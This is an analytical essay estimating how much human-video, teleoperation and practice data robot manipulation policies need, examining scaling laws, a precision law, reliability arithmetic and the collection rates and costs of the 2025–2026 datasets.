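A video of someone folding a shirt contains no robot commands, so the researchers had to derive actions from the images. Software worked out how the camera moved and located 21 points on each hand. The researchers used these points to calculate how the wrist moved over a short sequence, and how a robot hand with 22 movable joints would have to bend to copy the fingers. The policy then learned to predict these motions from an image and an instruction, much as it would learn from teleoperation.

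The full collection has 20,854 hours of video from 9,869 scenes, covering 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects. Much of it comes from shops, repair businesses and other workplaces, and only 9.5% from homes. The estimated hand positions are noisy, so the researchers also included 829 hours from a headset that tracks hands more accurately.

When Zheng and colleagues pretrained on wrist motion without finger motion, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early.

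### The scaling experiment

The researchers pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then post-trained each model on five tasks:

- rolling up a T-shirt and putting it in a basket
- separating one card from a deck and sorting it by colour
- moving a piece of fruit with tongs
- unscrewing a bottle cap
- transferring liquid between two tubes with a syringe

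Each task had 100 teleoperated demonstrations, except the T-shirt task, which had 20. The experiment therefore used human video in addition to 420 robot demonstrations, not in place of them.

Average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, with picking up the tongs worth 0.4 out of 1, so 0.71 doesn't mean that the robot finished 71% of its attempts.

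The test protocol specified two policies per setting, trained from different random seeds, with 10 trials per policy on each task except the bottle task, which had 16 according to the main text and 12 according to the appendix. That makes 112 or 104 trials at each data size, enough to be confident that 20,000 hours worked better than 1,000, but not to determine how performance rose in between.

The scaling law describes validation loss, in this case the mean squared error in predicting people's wrist and hand motions in 2,000 held-out recordings:

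L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the loss and D is the number of hours of video. The line fits the five points with an R² of 0.9983.

### Where the line reaches zero

The earlier scaling laws were power laws, in which each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the reducible error. This one is log-linear, so each doubling removes the same amount of loss, 0.003 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0021. Repeated subtraction eventually uses up the whole loss. A squared error can't be negative, so the real curve has to bend away from the line before then. Setting the loss to zero gives the point where the line runs out:

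0 = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

D = e^(0.024/0.003) = e^8 ≈ 2,981 hours

This can't be right, because the experiment went up to 20,000 hours, where the equation gives a loss of about −0.006. Rounding doesn't explain it, since any coefficients that round to the published ones still give a negative loss at 20,000 hours.

Perhaps D is in thousands of hours. The loss would then fall from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and the line would reach zero at about 3 million hours. Rounding of the coefficients alone could put that point anywhere from 0.8 million to 18 million hours. If the mistake was instead in the logarithm, which should be base 10, the line would reach zero at 100 million hours. I am guessing that D is in thousands of hours, and the calculations below assume it.

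A power law would look almost the same as the line over the tested range. The last column of this table uses a power law with an exponent of 0.154 and no error floor, fitted to the line's values at the five tested sizes.

| Hours of video | Loss on the log-linear line | Loss on the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | 0.0242 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0196 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0153 |
| 100,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0119 |
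| 1 million | 0.0033 | 0.0084 |
| 3 million | 0 | 0.0071 |

The line and the power law differ by at most 0.0003 up to 20,000 hours, but they imply very different data requirements. Halving the loss from 0.015 to 0.0075 would take about 245,000 hours on the line and 2.1 million on the power law.

The high R² doesn't settle whether the straight line or the power law is right. If five points lay exactly on a power law between the same end values, a straight line would still fit them with an R² of about 0.996. The published 0.9983 is slightly higher, which favours the line a little, but only between 1,000 and 20,000 hours. That range covers just over four doublings, and reaching 3 million hours would take about seven more.

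The error probably has a floor as well, because more video of the same kind would not remove mistakes in the estimated hand positions or differences in how people do the same job.

The choice of curve matters even more for the robot's score. If average completion kept rising by the same amount each time the hours doubled, it would reach 0.99 at about 155,000 hours. If the shortfall from a perfect score instead followed a power law with an exponent of 0.29, reaching 0.99 would take 1.9 billion hours. Both curves match the published scores at 1,000 and 20,000 hours exactly. Even the larger figure would apply only to five tasks that each have their own robot demonstrations, not to a generalist policy.

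Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond their data, which seems wise. Within that range, they report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true only if returns are measured per doubling of the data. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowered the loss by about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but took ten times as much new video.

### A second line, from stereo video

Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Motus2*, made the same kind of measurement with stereo video, in which two synchronized views provide information about depth. They pretrained on 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, with the same mix of sources at each size, and again found a log-linear trend:

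L ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 × ln(D)

With D in hours, this equation gives possible values, such as a loss of 0.063 at 2,000 hours and 0.051 at 20,000. The predicted loss reaches zero at e^20.2, or about 590 million hours, roughly 200 times the 3 million hours from the NVIDIA equation. The two groups represent hand motion differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable, but changing the units of a loss wouldn't alone change where its line reaches zero. This disagreement between the equations is a good reason not to treat either zero point as a data requirement.

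The stereo result supports the narrower claim that prediction keeps improving up to about 20,000 hours. But Bi and colleagues count raw hours, before removing unusable footage, and the stereo sources they list add up to only about 17,400 hours, less than the largest dataset in the experiment. One of those sources, with 6,000 hours, has the same name as the NVIDIA project, so the two studies may share some recordings.

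### Choosing a curve by its predictions

Meta's *RoboJEPA* used a better method to choose between curves, testing how well each formula predicted the errors of larger models left out of the fit. A power law whose exponent changes with scale predicted them best, but extra flexibility didn't always help. In simulation, one of the more complicated formulas did worse than the standard law.

The formulas also gave very different error floors for the same measurements. On the simulated scenes, the floor was 0.075 under the standard law and 0.171 under the formula with the changing exponent. Reaching an error of 0.1 would take a lot of data under the standard law but would be impossible under the other formula.

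The fitted floor in the better formula fell when the researchers trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and used sharper images. So the floor had partly reflected the training method, and better training might lower the floor for human video too.

*RoboJEPA* varied computing power instead of hours of data, so its winning formula may not suit human video, but its test could still be used. Fitting curves to 1,000 through 10,000 hours and predicting the loss at 20,000 would be a weak test, because the line and the power law would differ there by only about 0.0005. Predicting the loss at 100,000 hours would be a stronger test, because they differ there by about 0.0017. Bi and colleagues list an open collection of 100,500 single-camera hours, which would be enough. For a fair test, the new video would need to be as varied as the old.

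### Whether a lower loss means a better robot

All these curves measure errors in predicting motions, which matter for a data estimate only if they track what the robot can do. Zheng and colleagues found that task completion rose as validation loss fell across the five data sizes. But Lin's team found in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that prediction error was often a poor guide to real-world performance.

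The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zheng's models differed only in how much video they trained on. More video could improve both the loss and the robot's performance, so the two would be correlated even if the loss were a poor guide to which of two models trained on the same video works better. A harder test would compare models that trained on the same video but ended up with different losses.

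The tests also differed. Lin's policies worked in rooms that were not in their training data. Zheng's robots had demonstrations of each task, and the evaluators used an image overlay to set up the starting scene consistently. A lower loss on human video may show that a model has learned useful hand motions without showing that it will work in a new kitchen.

In Meta's experiments in a simulated kitchen, *RoboJEPA* models with more training compute were better at moving the robot's hand to a target. When an appliance blocked the direct path, performance was only weakly related to compute, and a model with 300 million parameters scored higher than one with a billion. Going around an obstacle requires predicting several moves ahead, which the models had hardly practised. After the change to ten-step training, performance followed compute much more closely.

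Success can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. When the task was to push an object towards a target, no model succeeded until training had used about 10^22 arithmetic operations, after which models began to succeed regardless of size. That point would have been hard to predict from the loss curve alone. The same could happen with hours of video, and then the average loss wouldn't show how much video a new skill requires.

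Bi and colleagues don't report robot performance at each data size in the stereo experiment. They did test the effect of human video as a whole, on five tasks with 20 trials each. A policy built on a general video model succeeded in none of the trials. With pretraining on human video and the same post-training, it succeeded in 51%. This is strong evidence that the video helped, but it doesn't show how much each additional hour helped.

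### When the human data match the robot's task

*EgoVerse*, presented at the RSS robotics conference in 2026, suggests that the value of an hour of human video depends heavily on what it shows. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues ran experiments under a shared protocol in several laboratories, using two robots with pairs of gripper arms mounted in different ways and one humanoid with dexterous hands. For each task, they combined robot demonstrations with 8 hours of varied human recordings and 2 hours of human recordings made in the robot's scene with the same objects. They then ran 20 trials in familiar settings and 20 in unfamiliar ones.

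Adding the human data improved performance by up to 30%, but one of the gripper robots got worse at putting groceries in a bag. People in the recordings opened the bag with both hands before filling it. That robot's demonstrations showed it propping the bag open with one gripper while loading with the other. Punamiya and colleagues suspect that the robot's build forced this different strategy and that the conflicting examples confused the policy.

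A further experiment varied the human data while keeping the robot data fixed. Neither the 8 hours of varied recordings nor the matched recordings produced a significant gain on their own. Combining two hours of each helped, and increasing the varied recordings to 8 hours helped more. The matched recordings seem to show the policy how human motions correspond to the robot's, after which it can learn from recordings of people working elsewhere.

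Once there was a moderate amount of data, recording in more scenes reduced prediction error more than recording longer in the same ones, much as Lin's team had found with robot scores. But Punamiya and colleagues measured only errors in predicting human motion in this part of the study, and they acknowledge that these errors don't directly measure robot performance.

Matched data may matter less at larger scale, which could explain why performance in the NVIDIA study rose with video that nobody had matched to the robot. With 20,000 hours, a model may find shared structure in hand motions that it can't find in 8 hours. The training methods also differed. Zheng's team trained on human video first and robot data afterwards, while Punamiya's mixed the two throughout. No experiment has yet varied both the total hours and the degree of matching.

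Zheng and colleagues tested matched data in an intermediate stage that they left out of the scaling experiment. They recorded 344 tabletop tasks, with about 30 human and 5 robot recordings of each, totaling about 50 human hours and 4 robot hours. The people wore the same kind of motion-tracking gloves as the robot's operators, and the cameras had matching viewpoints. Pretraining on video alone beat training on this small matched set alone in most tasks, and using both worked best.

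With both stages, the policy could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 matched human ones. Its success rate was 0.88 for folding a shirt and 0.55 for unscrewing water bottles. For the bottle task, it received a separate set of demonstrations for each of three bottles. Policies that skipped either stage failed. The matched set included neither task but did contain similar movements, so the result doesn't show that a policy can learn an entirely unfamiliar motion this way.

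The stereo-video policy's success rate also rose, from 51% to 84%, after Bi and colleagues added an intermediate stage with more than 100 hours of data, which combined robot recordings with some matched human ones. They didn't test the two kinds of recordings separately, so the gain can't be credited to matching alone.

None of these experiments measures the tenfold saving in robot data that Paxton assumed human video would bring. The NVIDIA scaling runs kept the robot demonstrations fixed and changed only the amount of video. Measuring the saving would also require training policies without video on increasing numbers of robot demonstrations until one matched the score of 0.71. The one-demonstration result does not establish a hundredfold saving over the usual 100, because it comes from different tasks and each new shirt or bottle still needed its own 100 human demonstrations.

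## What higher precision and reliability cost in demonstrations

Most of the estimates so far concern unfamiliar rooms and objects. For a robot that assembles electronics at one bench, the difficulty is placing a part within a millimetre or so, thousands of times in a row. *The Curse of Precision* estimates how many demonstrations tighter tolerances require, and the number soon exceeds what anyone could record.

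In three simulated tasks, a robot arm pushed a square peg into a square hole, stacked two slender blocks, and rolled a ball through a distant circular target. For the peg, the permitted positional error is the clearance between peg and hole, which the researchers varied from 10 mm down to 4 mm. Scripted programs that knew every object's exact position demonstrated the first two tasks, and a policy trained by trial and error demonstrated the third. The researchers trained separate policies on different numbers of successful demonstrations, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000.

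The exponent for the failure rate fell from 0.72 at a clearance of 10 mm to 0.35 at 5 mm and 0.19 at 4 mm. Cutting failures by 90% would take about 24 times as much data at 10 mm and about 180,000 times as much at 4 mm. The median exponent that Sartor and Thompson found implies about 41,000 times as much.

### The precision law

A second formula gives the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed success rate as the tolerance shrinks:

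log N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the permitted error in millimetres, so a smaller P means a stricter task. Each success rate has its own fitted values of m and n. The constant c, also in millimetres, is the limit precision, the value of P at which N becomes infinite. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its two sets of fitted values agree only if the base is 2.

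For the peg at 90% success, m = 28.62, n = 7.42 and c = 2.35 mm. With a clearance of 5 mm,

log₂ N = 28.62/(5 − 2.35) + 7.42 ≈ 18.22

N ≈ 2^18.22 ≈ 305,000

| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | about 430 | about 2,300 |
| 7 mm | about 710 | about 12,000 |
| 5 mm | about 1,900 | about 305,000 |
| 4 mm | about 7,300 | about 29 million |
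| 3 mm | about 1.9 million | about 3 quadrillion |

N grows this fast because it is the product of a fixed factor, 2^n, and a second factor, 2^(m/(P − c)). Halving the distance between P and c doubles the exponent of the second factor, which squares that factor. At 90% success, the second factor is about 13 at 10 mm, 180 at 6.2 mm and 32,000 at 4.3 mm. N has no upper bound as P approaches c.

Precision is how small an error the task permits, and reliability is how often the robot stays within that limit. They are separate requirements, but the table shows that raising either one increases the data needed to improve the other. Going from 50% to 90% success takes about five times as much data at a 10 mm tolerance and nearly 4,000 times as much at 4 mm.

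### What the limit precision represents

No policy was trained near 2.35 mm. The researchers tried many values of c and kept the one that best fitted the curves for 50%, 70% and 90% success together. The requirements for 90% success were also extrapolated, since even at 10 mm the fitted failure rate is still about 14% with 2,000 demonstrations.

A formula with no precision limit (c = 0) fits the 90% requirements somewhat less well, with an R² of about 0.93 instead of 0.99. It gives 1.3 billion demonstrations at 3 mm and 27 trillion at 2 mm. The published law has no solution at 2 mm, so 2 mm is out of reach in practice under either formula. The experiments are good evidence that imitation becomes impractical somewhere below 4 mm in this set-up, but weaker evidence for a hard limit at 2.35 mm.

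The paper argues that c belongs to the whole system of sensors, demonstrator and task, and it changed these one at a time for the peg:

| Change | Limit precision c |
|---|---|
| Original set-up | 2.35 mm |
| No camera on the robot's wrist | 3.85 mm |
| More direct demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in the objects and their positions | 1.00 mm |

Without the wrist camera, a 4 mm clearance is only 0.15 mm above the limit. At that clearance, a close view of the hole therefore helps more than any number of extra demonstrations.

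More surprisingly, replacing the demonstration program with a less reliable one produced better training data. The original program paused at the hole and made two corrective movements, and it succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, with the failures discarded. A policy that receives only the current image can't distinguish whether the original program is about to correct its aim or has just done so, and the direct insertions remove that ambiguity.

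In the last row, reducing the variation made the problem easier without improving the robot, and c fell by more than half. A generalist has to handle far more variation than this one peg task contained, so its limit for the same insertion could well be higher, unless what it learns elsewhere makes up for that.

Cameras also can't measure how hard one part presses against another. *PRISM* (2026), a dataset of industrial tasks performed by real robots, compared policies trained on 100 and 200 demonstrations per task. Doubling the demonstrations helped substantially, but performance stayed far from satisfactory on moving parts and on work that needs careful force control. The paper recommends better use of force and touch sensing. If that is right, some of the apparent need for more demonstrations comes from having too little information in each one.

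### How failures accumulate

Longer tasks require each step to be more reliable. If a task has k steps that each succeed independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^k.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |

To complete 20 steps 99% of the time, a robot can fail at only about one step in 2,000. Cutting failures twentyfold, from one step in 100 to one in 2,000, takes about 64 times as much data at the exponent for the 10 mm peg and about 7 million times as much at the exponent for the 4 mm peg.

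Multiplying the steps' success rates can underestimate or overestimate the success rate for the whole task. If all the failures happen in one badly lit kitchen, they fall on the same few attempts, and the overall success rate is higher than p^k. But a shirt laid down slightly crooked in one step is harder to fold in the next, so success rates measured from tidy starting positions overstate how well the robot will do the steps in sequence.

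Independence also fails when a robot can notice an error and try again. If a step succeeds 90% of the time and the robot can retry it twice with the same odds, the step fails only once in 1,000 times. But the robot has to notice the failure and be able to undo it. If it misses one failure in ten, even unlimited retries raise the step's success rate only to 98.9%, and a task with 20 such steps succeeds 80% of the time.

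Few demonstrations show a robot how to retry. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the DROID episodes it studied. It also cites policies that hung a T-shirt on a hanger about 75% of the time after training on more than 5,000 demonstrations. In the paper's own method, a person watches the policy and takes over when it seems about to fail. They move the robot back to a familiar position and then complete that part of the task, which ends the episode.

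On three real two-armed tasks, including shirt hanging, this method outperformed the previous best with a tenth of the data collection time. Moving back to a familiar position is easier to learn than insertion, because the robot can return to any of many positions. Hu and colleagues argue that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries, which holds if the retries are independent. A policy that receives the same image and repeats the same mistake would gain much less, although success in their tests did rise with the number of recoveries.

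### Practice instead of more demonstrations

The precision law describes pure imitation, and the paper that proposes it lists practice as future work. In reinforcement learning, a robot practices the task and an algorithm makes the actions that led to success more likely. Failures then become useful data. Demonstrations remain important at the start, when a robot seldom succeeds by chance, as they were for the simulated robot that learned to hammer a nail.

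*RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete accounting. It covers robots trained on eight real tasks, including folding towels, pouring and unscrewing. The hours below are totals for all eight tasks.

| Stage | Data added | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 12.5 hours of demonstrations | 67.8% |
| Learning from stored attempts | 45.3 hours of practice | 91.8% |
| Learning during further attempts | 39.5 hours of practice | 100% |

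The second stage cut the failure rate from about 32% to 8%. At Sartor and Thompson's mean exponent for familiar conditions, achieving the same reduction with demonstrations alone would take about 34 times as many, or more than 400 hours. This rough comparison supports the view that the last gains need not come from demonstrations.

The 100% success rate may overstate reliability, because most tasks had only 50 test trials. A robot with a true success rate of 94% would pass all 50 about one time in 20. Towel folding is stronger evidence, since it succeeded in all 250 trials. The policies also did worse when conditions changed, with 80% success on towels of a new shape. Pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time after one to three hours of extra training.

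For a generalist, the limited transfer matters more than the hours per task. Practice averaged about 10.6 robot hours per task, so 1,000 tasks would need 10,600 hours if nothing carried over between them, which is small compared with the totals in earlier estimates. If every task also needed separate practice in each of 1,000 homes, the total would be 10.6 million hours.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) applied practice to a policy pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The method trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that brings success closer than expected gets a positive label. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and when it runs, it is given the positive label as an input so that it produces good actions.

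A policy reached 97% success on a strict version of T-shirt folding, which required the collar to be centred and facing up, after two rounds of 600 attempts each without any human corrections. Those attempts would have taken about 67 robot hours if each had used the full 200 seconds allowed. On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso, practice combined with human corrections roughly halved the failures. People still reset the scene and judged the results.

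Practice can also be short when it concentrates on the difficult part of a task. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) kept a large pretrained policy fixed and trained a small network to adjust its movements. The four tasks, which included plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable, can require precision of a millimetre or less, finer than any limit in the simulated peg experiments. Within a few hours, success at inserting a screw rose from 20% to 65%. This shows that 2.35 mm is not a general limit for robots that learn, but a 35% failure rate is still far too high for a factory.

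*Res-HIL* (2026) likewise starts with a pretrained policy and adds human guidance during practice. Ten minutes of practice raised success to 100% on an easy peg task and 92% on a cable task. Those ten minutes don't include the data used to pretrain the policy.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the robot's practice and how much from human corrections. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared two methods given the same amount of demonstrations and corrections. The reinforcement learning method reached 100% success on representative tasks, and people eventually stopped intervening. When the robot instead learned by imitating the corrections, its performance fluctuated and did not reliably improve.

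A person's corrections may be precise in one direction and arbitrary in another, which would make them poor examples to copy. *BEE* (2026) therefore keeps the policy close to the human's corrections only in the directions where they are consistent. It reports an average success rate of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for the better of two alternatives.

The interventions may not require people. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software made the interventions, and the robot started from one demonstration, compared with 20 for the human-guided method. On five of six tasks, the software-guided method reached 100% success at least as quickly as the human-guided one.

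### Whether occasional remote help lowers the requirement

A robot's policy can fail more often if the robot can call a person for help. Suppose its owner accepts one uncorrected failure in 1,000 attempts, and the robot notices 95% of its failures in time to ask for help. The policy can then fail 2% of the time, because only 5% of those failures go unnoticed. Relaxing the target failure rate from 0.1% to 2% cuts the data requirement by a factor of 64 at the exponent for the 10 mm peg. It may also lift the target above the error floor.

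The saving depends on how many of its failures the robot notices. If it catches only half of them, the policy can fail at most 0.2% of the time, and the data requirement falls by a factor of about 2.6. Help also has to arrive before the failure causes damage, which is easy when a towel is misplaced but hard when a glass is falling.

*Recova* (2026) raised mean success from 23.8% to 77.5% by training policies on corrections that people made when they took over from the robot. Adding learned recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. In a 14-minute session with four robot stations, the policy completed 22 of 31 episodes, and people controlled the robots for 11% of the combined station time. At that rate, one operator could cover at most nine stations, and fewer in practice because several would sometimes need help at once.

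The need for human help can fall quickly, because each takeover gives the robot a correction to learn from. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. But a generalist would keep meeting new tasks, and might need as much help at the start of each one.

Verifying a high reliability target takes as many test attempts with remote help as without it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected failure, testers need about 3,000 consecutive attempts without such a failure, including any that a person rescued. Generalist says that some tasks would need success rates above the 99% its GEN-1 model reached. Testing alone could take longer for those tasks than the hour of robot data behind each of GEN-1's results.

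## How fast manipulation data are being collected

Around 2023, the largest robot datasets used in research held a few tens of hours. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* attributes this figure to Karl Pertsch, an organizer of Open X-Embodiment, which pooled about 2,000 hours from 21 institutions within a few months. By November 2026, NVIDIA alone had a million hours of recordings of people. That total isn't directly comparable to Open X-Embodiment's, which counts recordings of robots.

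### Stocks and rates

Open robot datasets are still small. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presented ABC-130K in June 2026, with 134,806 teleoperated episodes of 195 two-armed tasks. In September, Understanding AI called it the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, but RoboMIND may be larger. A Beijing centre has released more than 300,000 two-armed recordings under that name, according to Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*. The article doesn't give the total hours, but an average of 43 seconds per recording would be enough to exceed the total for ABC-130K, whose episodes average 95 seconds.

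Companies hold much more. Maniformer, a data company that grew out of AgiBot, reports its robot hours in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026). It also records people without robots, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a Huxiu article about garment workers who wear head cameras for an extra 10 yuan an hour. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) covers Micro1, a Californian firm whose contributors film their housework. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) gives NVIDIA's total, and *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (Emirates247, 2026) gives the daily output of a state-funded centre in Wuhan.

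| Date | Collector or dataset | Hours | Type of hour | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | about 2,000 | robot | organizer, in Davison |
| by 2025 | Physical Intelligence (π0) | about 10,000 | teleoperated robot | Goldberg's interview and a company talk |
| 2025 | Scale AI | over 100,000 that year | teleoperated and autonomous robots | company, in Davison |
| Nov 2025 | Generalist (GEN-0) | 270,000, plus over 10,000 a week | people with wearable devices | Generalist |
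| Mar 2026 | Wuhan centre | about 100 usable a day | teleoperated robot | manager, in Emirates247 |
| Apr 2026 | Generalist (GEN-1) | over 500,000 | people with wearable devices | Generalist |
| Apr 2026 | Micro1 | over 160,000 a month | head camera | company, in Yang |
| Jun 2026 | ABC-130K | 3,553 | teleoperated robot | Allshire and colleagues |
| Jul 2026 | Xiaomi | over 100,000 | manipulation recorded without robots | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* |
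| Aug 2026 | Maniformer | over 1 million | mainly people with wearable devices | company, in 易 |
| 2026 | Beijing centre | nearly 30,000 delivered to clients | robot | director, in Global Times |
| Nov 2026 | Maniformer | 207,030 | robot | *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* |
| Nov 2026 | NVIDIA | 1 million, of which 100,000 open | head-camera video with hand tracking | company, in O’Shei |

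Most of these figures come from the companies themselves and can't be audited by outsiders, but Generalist's two totals can at least be compared with each other. Going from 270,000 hours to 500,000 in five months takes about 10,600 hours a week, close to the rate the company gave in November. The company also said then that the rate was accelerating, so either the acceleration was slight or "over half a million" was a cautious figure.

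The rows can't be added up, even within one type of hour, because Maniformer sells data to other developers and the same recording may appear in both a seller's total and a buyer's. GF Securities, a Chinese broker cited by Global Times, puts the world's stock of multimodal interaction data at under 500,000 hours (less than 5% of 10 million). Generalist alone had more than that in April, so the broker must be leaving out most recordings of people.

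Some of the largest announcements give a target or a number of videos rather than the hours collected so far. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years from as many as 600,000 people, which is only about 17 hours each. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, says people have uploaded 37.5 million videos to its Index app. That would be 625,000 hours if the average video lasted a minute and about 104,000 if it lasted ten seconds.

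### What a thousand teleoperated robots would yield

The yearly output of a teleoperation site is

yearly hours = robots × operating hours per day × days per year × usable share

In Wuhan, 70 trainers work eight-hour shifts with 46 robots. If each robot works one shift, the site has 368 robot-hours a day, and its 100 usable hours are 27% of them. Assuming 250 working days a year, 1,000 robots would give

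1,000 × 8 × 250 × 0.27 = 540,000 hours

That is about 10,400 hours a week, nearly the same as Generalist's rate from wearable devices in November 2025. It would take about 1,500 trainers at Wuhan's ratio. The robots would cost 350 million yuan, or roughly $51 million, at the 350,000 yuan Wuhan paid for each.

If Wuhan's robots work two shifts, the usable share falls to 14%, but the answer stays at 540,000 because each robot still produces about 2.2 usable hours a day. The other rows of this table use assumed values to show how much a better-run site could gain.

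| Operating hours per day | Days per year | Usable share | Usable hours from 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 27% (Wuhan, one shift) | 540,000 |
| 8 | 250 | 50% | 1 million |
| 16 | 250 | 27% | 1.1 million |
| 16 | 300 | 50% | 2.4 million |

China may already have several thousand robots collecting manipulation data. More than 70 training grounds were operating by the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction. If the 70 averaged 46 robots each, they would have about 3,200. Bernstein analysts estimate that about a fifth of China's roughly 20,000 humanoid shipments in 2025 were sold for data collection, which gives about 4,000. At Wuhan's output per robot, either fleet would produce around 2 million usable hours a year. This is a rough guess, because the Wuhan site is still in an exploratory phase, according to its manager, and other sites may do much better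 or worse.

The usable share is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. Beijing's centre reports that over 95% of its data qualify, but this is presumably the share of recordings that pass inspection, which excludes time spent not recording. Applying 95% to a whole shift in Wuhan would overstate the shift's output by a factor of 3.5.

Operators spend much of a shift on work other than the demonstration itself. *SuperSuit* (2026) includes time spent on resets, failed attempts and robot recovery when it measures collection speed, but excludes later annotation and about 10 minutes of calibration for each hardware configuration. The operator in its tests had about 1,000 hours of experience, so a centre that hires hundreds of people can't assume the same speed. At Maniformer, six operators took five to seven weeks to go from roughly 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030.

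Operators also tire. In Maniformer's tests, they worked for about 62 minutes at an ordinary screen before reporting discomfort, and for about 19 minutes in a virtual-reality headset. (The headset average excludes sessions of 3 and 8 minutes as outliers; including them lowers it to about 16 minutes.) Delay in the controls also slows operators down. In a simulated reaching task with a 2 cm target, an extra 200 milliseconds of delay doubled the average completion time from about 13 seconds to 26.

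Counting hours of data doesn't show how much of that time was wasted. When Maniformer let operators control the robot's base, waist, head and arms at the same time, the median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table fell from 35.7 seconds to 16.7. At those speeds, an hour of continuous recording would hold about 216 demonstrations instead of 101. Slower demonstrations may also be worse to learn from, since policies trained on recordings with needless detours reproduced about 90% of the extra path length.

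A successful demonstration can fail to record the reason for what the robot did. Maniformer placed a block outside the robot camera's view and asked operators to pick it up with the nearer arm. Operators standing in the room could see the block, but the policy trained on their recordings could not, and it chose the correct arm in half of 30 trials, no better than chance. When the operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly every time. A quality check based only on success would accept both sets of recordings.

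Teleoperation is expensive as well as slow. 易 reports market prices of about 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour ($70 to $145). Wuhan's mock kitchens and bedrooms cost 200 million yuan to build. Spread over five years at 25,000 usable hours a year, that comes to 1,600 yuan an hour before wages, which is more than the data would sell for. A site like this depends on public money unless its output rises substantially.

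### Handheld devices and head cameras

When people record tasks without a robot, the number of recordings depends mainly on how many of them take part. *XRZero-G0* (2026) describes a wearable rig that operators used to record over 2,000 hours of data across 3,000 tasks. Their peak speed was 93.2 episodes an hour, or about one every 39 seconds, though they reached it in a dedicated speed test.

*Cortex 2.0* (2026), a system for warehouse robots, trains on all three kinds of data. In this system, handheld grippers are particularly useful for contact-heavy jobs such as sorting screws, while teleoperation suits long tasks and soft objects.

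| | Teleoperation | Handheld or wearable gripper | Head camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | about 2.2 usable hours per robot per day (Wuhan) | up to 93 episodes an hour | about 40 raw hours per person per month (Micro1) |
| Price per hour in China | 500–1,000 yuan | 100–300 yuan | 100–300 yuan |
| Main gaps | operators often can't feel what the robot touches | robot arm motion; force, unless the device has a sensor | robot motion, force, touch and precise finger positions |

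Pay for the people who wear the cameras varies widely. Jacobs, in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores*, reports about $80 for two usable hours in Los Angeles. Inc. Russia, citing Business Insider, reports that the company Shift pays up to $30 an hour and Human Archive mostly $1 to $10. Shift paid out about $10 million in 2026, which at no more than $30 an hour would cover at least 333,000 hours.

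Maniformer's crowdsourcing app pays 20 yuan for each accepted hour of recording, rising to 45 with the highest daily bonus. 易 tried it by recording about half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores, and earned less than 10 yuan for a little over 20 accepted minutes. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so a contributor has to record for an hour or two to cover the rent.

The wearer's pay is only a small part of the final cost. According to an unnamed expert in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*, capturing an hour costs about 100 yuan, but preparing it for robot training costs another 500 to 700. The total of 600 to 800 yuan would be well above the 100 to 300 yuan that 易 found on the market. Perhaps the cheaper hours have only basic labels, while the expert meant footage prepared to one customer's specification. If so, processed video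 can cost as much as teleoperation, and how much a buyer saves by leaving out the robot depends on how much processing they need.

Sellers also disagree about how much footage is usable. Objectways, a data-labelling company, finds about half of its contractors' submissions usable. Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics argues in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time* that an hour of raw footage may contain five usable minutes or less. Micro1's 160,000 hours a month would yield about 80,000 usable hours by Objectways' estimate and at most about 13,000 by Causo's. By comparison, Generalist was recording about 43,000 hours a month in late 2025.

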